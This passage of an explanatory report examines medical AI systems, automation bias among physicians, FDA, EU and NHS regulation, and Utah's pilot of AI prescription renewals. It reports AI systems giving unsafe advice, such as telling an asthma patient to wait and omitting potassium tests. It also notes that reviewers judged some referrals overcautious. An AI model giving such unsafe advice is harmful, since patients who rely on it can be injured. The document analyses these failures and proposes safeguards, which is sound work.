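Patel blames the lower scores on exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether physicians would have done better without it. It does show that trained physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even when they are free to reject it. Errors in half of the cases are also far more than a hospital should accept. If errors were rare, fewer patients would be affected, but doctors might check less carefully after 50 correct suggestions in a row.

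### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many knowledge-infused systems show their sources or the path they followed through a graph, which should make their advice easier to check. For example, a doctor can follow a citation and discover that the guideline applies only to younger patients. Most of the physicians who tried the flu system could find the source, but the study did not test whether they would notice when the advice was wrong.

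A correct explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. It then said this did not prove immediate respiratory failure, and advised him to wait. A knowledge graph or a citation would probably support both statements, but the advice to wait was wrong.

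Citations help even less with omissions. If the answer about lisinopril cites reliable sources for the cough and the dizziness, it looks more trustworthy, but the patient can't learn from those sources that the answer should have mentioned potassium. A list of the information the system lacked might be more useful, with entries such as "No potassium result on record" or "Other medicines not stated".

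To find out whether explanations help, researchers could give users a mixture of right and wrong advice, show explanations to a randomly chosen half of them, and calculate

discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted.

Suppose users without explanations accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points in both groups, so the explanations have increased trust but haven't helped users tell right advice from wrong. If 50 answers in every 1,000 are wrong, users with explanations accept 30 of them instead of 25. The explanations would probably still look like a success in a satisfaction survey.

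### How far the evidence applies to knowledge-infused models

Most of these studies tested general models, so they are a better guide to how people use medical AI than to the effect of adding knowledge. Explicit knowledge would probably prevent some of the failures more easily than others.

| Failure | Could explicit knowledge help? |
| --- | --- |
| Advising someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait | Yes. A fixed rule could send every such patient to hospital. |
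| Missing a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy | Yes, if the record says that the patient is pregnant. |
| Treating worsening asthma as moderate | Partly. A guideline can list danger signs, but the system has to notice that the patient is getting worse. |
| Patients leaving out important facts | Only if the system uses its knowledge to ask for them. |
| Doctors accepting wrong advice | Only if the knowledge prevents the error or helps the doctor notice it. |

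Penda's history supports using rules where they fit. In 2019 and 2020, it built decision trees for some common conditions into its records system. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although other efforts to improve care were also under way. But the rules covered too few situations, so Penda turned to a language model.

Retrieval may help with triage too. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, which looks up medical sources for doctors, on the same 60 descriptions that ChatGPT Health had received. OpenEvidence's mistakes tended towards caution. The comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two products have different users and probably different models and instructions.

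In their review, Zhao and colleagues found few prospective studies that followed knowledge-infused systems as people used them. AI Consult has the strongest trial described here, but its knowledge is a set of guideline summaries in a prompt, and the trial couldn't show what those summaries added. That would have required giving both groups the tool, one with the summaries and one without. ProKnow, the graph-scored drug model and Lung-R1 were trained with medical knowledge, but they were tested on prepared questions, invented scenarios or existing records. Those results can't show whether a patient would mention a second drug or whether a doctor would act on a warning.

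## What must be shown before a hospital or regulator allows use?

Few products will have a trial as large as AI Consult's, so hospitals and regulators must decide what other evidence is enough. They start with the intended use, which covers what the software is for, who uses it, on which patients and in what setting. The same database entry about lisinopril and spironolactone could supply a reference page for doctors or a program that renews prescriptions by itself. An error in the entry would be far more dangerous in the renewal program.

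In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's proposal to judge risk by the consequences of a wrong output and by how much the software does on its own. The four levels below are the FDA's, but the examples and evidence are illustrations.

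| What the software does | Example for the man with heart failure | Evidence a hospital could ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informs | Shows his doctor the published interaction between his two drugs | The source and date of each entry, and tests of whether the search finds the right one |
| Directs an action | Advises his doctor to order a potassium test within a week | Blinded review by clinicians, and a study of whether doctors notice wrong advice |
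| Acts under supervision | Prepares the test order for his doctor to sign | The same, with a count of how many faulty orders doctors sign |
| Acts alone | Renews his lisinopril | A prospective study of errors and patients' health, with a doctor checking every early decision before it takes effect |

The user matters too, because a patient is less likely than a doctor to recognise a wrong answer. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients less directive.

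### The American test of independent review

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from the law on medical devices. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The FDA's advice is not binding, but the four conditions come from the law itself. To qualify, software must:

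1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as test results and guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
4. enable that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An alert to the man's doctor about his two drugs could qualify. The FDA's examples include drug-interaction alerts and software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. A chatbot that gives the man the same warning would be a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some software.

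For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling doctors who the software is for, what information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what data they used. The output should also list the relevant facts about the patient and any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. A tool that decides whether a swelling tongue is an emergency would therefore be a device.

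The January revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that recommends a single option. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

The FDA does not review the evidence for a product that qualifies for the exemption as it would for a device. Qualifying therefore doesn't mean the product has passed a safety test, and the hospital has to review the evidence itself.

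The FDA's August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, did not change these rules. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* on 3 November that the FDA still plans to develop a policy. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

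### Does a knowledge graph used only in training help?

The graph helps a little, because a developer could tell doctors which databases went into it, when they were last updated and how the scorer used them. That covers part of the description of methods and data that the FDA recommends. But Abdullah and colleagues' drug model runs without its graph after training, so doctors can't trace its advice about the man to a particular entry.

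One of the FDA's examples suggests that describing how software was trained is not enough. In the example, software reads patients' records and recommends what to do after a mammogram. The developer states that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA still considers the software a device because doctors can't tell which details of the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors influenced the recommendation.

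The evidence shown to the doctor with the answer matters more. Suppose the software retrieves the official drug label for lisinopril and displays the relevant passage beside the man's medicines and latest potassium result, or a note that there is no result. His doctor can then check the advice, whether or not a graph was used in training. A written explanation without these sources gives the doctor much less to check.

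Even then, the fourth condition concerns whether doctors *can* review the advice, and trials of automation bias suggest that many won't review it carefully. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the condition. A hospital could ask for such a test with some wrong recommendations included.

### Three kinds of clinical evidence

If a product is a medical device, its maker needs clinical evidence. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, set out a three-part evaluation for medical software in 2017.

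| Part | Question | Evidence for an alert about lisinopril with spironolactone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid clinical association | Does the output correspond to a real condition or risk? | Studies and guidelines showing that the combination can raise potassium, and an audit of the entry that records this |
| Analytical validation | Does the software turn its inputs into the correct output? | Tests with brand names, misspellings, missing results and repeated runs |
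| Clinical validation | Does the output achieve its purpose for the intended patients in real care? | A study showing that more patients have their blood tests on time and fewer develop dangerous potassium levels |

A well-sourced knowledge graph contributes mainly to the first part, but can't complete it where entries omit the conditions under which they apply. This part is also harder for a language model than for a simple alert. The maker of an alert has to justify one message, but a chatbot can give advice on thousands of subjects, so its maker has to narrow the intended use or find evidence for each kind of advice.

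The second part risks circular evaluation. Abdullah and colleagues avoid this by using physician ratings, but their scenarios were invented and so provide no clinical validation. AI Consult has gone furthest on the third part, but its randomised trial left the effect on treatment failure uncertain.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not exempt software because a clinician can review the reasons for its recommendations. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, and into class III, the highest class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that recommends drugs for the man could therefore fall into class III. For class IIa and above, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the product before the maker can sell it.

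AI software that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and test accuracy and robustness. For a knowledge-infused model, it would be sensible to apply the same data controls to the graph and the rubrics as to the training text.

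A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device rules apply in the meantime. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices, so makers need to check the current status of that proposal.

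### England's safety standards and the hazard log

In England, two NHS standards apply to health software in addition to medical device law. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Both require a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. They also require a safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

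Here is an invented hospital entry for the man with heart failure:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | He starts lisinopril while taking spironolactone, and nobody notices his potassium rising. This could kill him. |
| Cause | His record omits spironolactone, the interaction table has a gap, the model leaves out the blood tests, or his doctor dismisses the warning. |
| Encoded goal | Advice to start lisinopril must ask about other medicines and include potassium and kidney tests. This is a hard constraint. |
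| Check | A fixed rule blocks the advice unless the record contains a recent potassium result, a confirmed list of medicines and a date for the next test. The rule uses a different database from the one used in training. |
| Evidence | The rule blocked all 300 faulty answers in a test, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. A monthly audit counts patients who missed their blood test. |
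| Remaining risk | He may take a medicine that nobody has recorded, or miss the test. Death is possible but very unlikely. The hospital accepts this risk while the audit continues. |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist owns the rule, the heart failure nurse contacts patients who miss tests, and the clinical safety officer approves the entry. |

Writing down the causes can expose a weakness in the checks. If another hospital prescribed the spironolactone and the prescription never reached his record, neither the model nor the rule will detect it, so the entry requires someone to confirm his medicines with him.

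The hospital can't simply copy the manufacturer's log, because the manufacturer may have tested the rule with up-to-date blood results, while the hospital's laboratory system might deliver them a day late.

### Changing the model or its knowledge

Approval applies to the version that the hospital or regulator examined. A language model product can change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval method, guardrails or knowledge, and another company may make the change. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that makers may need to monitor the general model they built on as well as their own product.

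In the US, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. A hospital can require something similar in its contract:

1. Record the version of the model, prompt, knowledge source and rules behind every answer.
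2. Before a change, list the hazards it could affect.
3. Repeat the tests for those hazards and for every hard constraint, and add new cases that the developers haven't seen.
4. Run the new version alongside the old one for a while without showing its answers to anyone.
5. Keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

How much testing an update needs depends on where the knowledge is stored. If it is in a retrieval system, a pharmacist can edit the entry and check that the new advice appears and the old page doesn't. After retraining a model, the hospital needs to repeat much more of the original review.

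### When to withdraw a system

Monitoring is most useful when the hospital has decided in advance which results will make it act. One confirmed violation of a hard constraint could be enough to suspend the affected function until someone has found the cause. More common, less severe errors need a threshold that allows for chance variation.

Suppose a hospital tolerates moderate errors in 1% of answers and has clinicians review 300 answers a month, so it expects about three errors. It will withdraw the system if they find eight or more in a month. With a true error rate of 1%, the count would reach eight in only about one month in 100. If the rate doubled to 2%, it would reach eight in only about one month in four, and at 4%, in about nine months out of ten. To notice a doubling sooner, the hospital has to review more answers or accept more false alarms.

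A lower threshold could trigger an investigation instead of a withdrawal. The hospital should also watch for missed blood tests, overridden alerts and complaints, since a reviewer who sees only the answer may not learn that spironolactone was missing from the record. Staff also need a plan for working without the system, or they will be reluctant to switch it off.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts this will happen easily, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set requirements for judging an AI device's varied outputs.

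### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is using staged human review to test whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

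Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that it can renew 190 drugs. According to Medical Economics (2026), the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, and the system must refer possible drug interactions to a doctor. Either rule, if applied strictly, should prevent automatic renewal of the man's combination.

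Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is evidence for a different intended use, because urgent-care patients come in with a new problem. The danger in renewing a prescription is that something has changed since the last one, such as the patient's kidney function or other medicines.

Accounts of the review stages differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a doctor checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. The first plan is much stricter at the start, because 250 patients in total might include only a few who take any one class of drug. Even if doctors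 found no serious errors in 250 renewals for one class, that result would be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%.

Reviewing a 10% sample is also a slow way to find rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers will find about one for every 10,000 renewals issued, and by then about ten patients will have received a dangerous renewal.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, when doctors reviewed every decision. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Without the review, those renewals (about 65 of every 1,000 requests) would have gone ahead without that information, though not all of them would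 have been harmful. The doctors considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, but the state regards that caution as appropriate for a new system.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents in an update about three months into the pilot. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

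In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every decision. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects to the next stage, when human review becomes occasional. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. TechTarget reports that she also finds the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injured patients, and worries that vendors could later make big changes with less scrutiny. Doctronic does have malpractice insurance for the system.

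Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment to include pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Another limitation of the 91% agreement is that the doctors based their judgements on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention spironolactone and the AI didn't ask, the AI and the doctor could both approve an unsafe renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Before doctors stop checking every renewal, independent reviewers could compare a sample of decisions with the patients' full records and count the dangers that both the AI and the first doctor missed.
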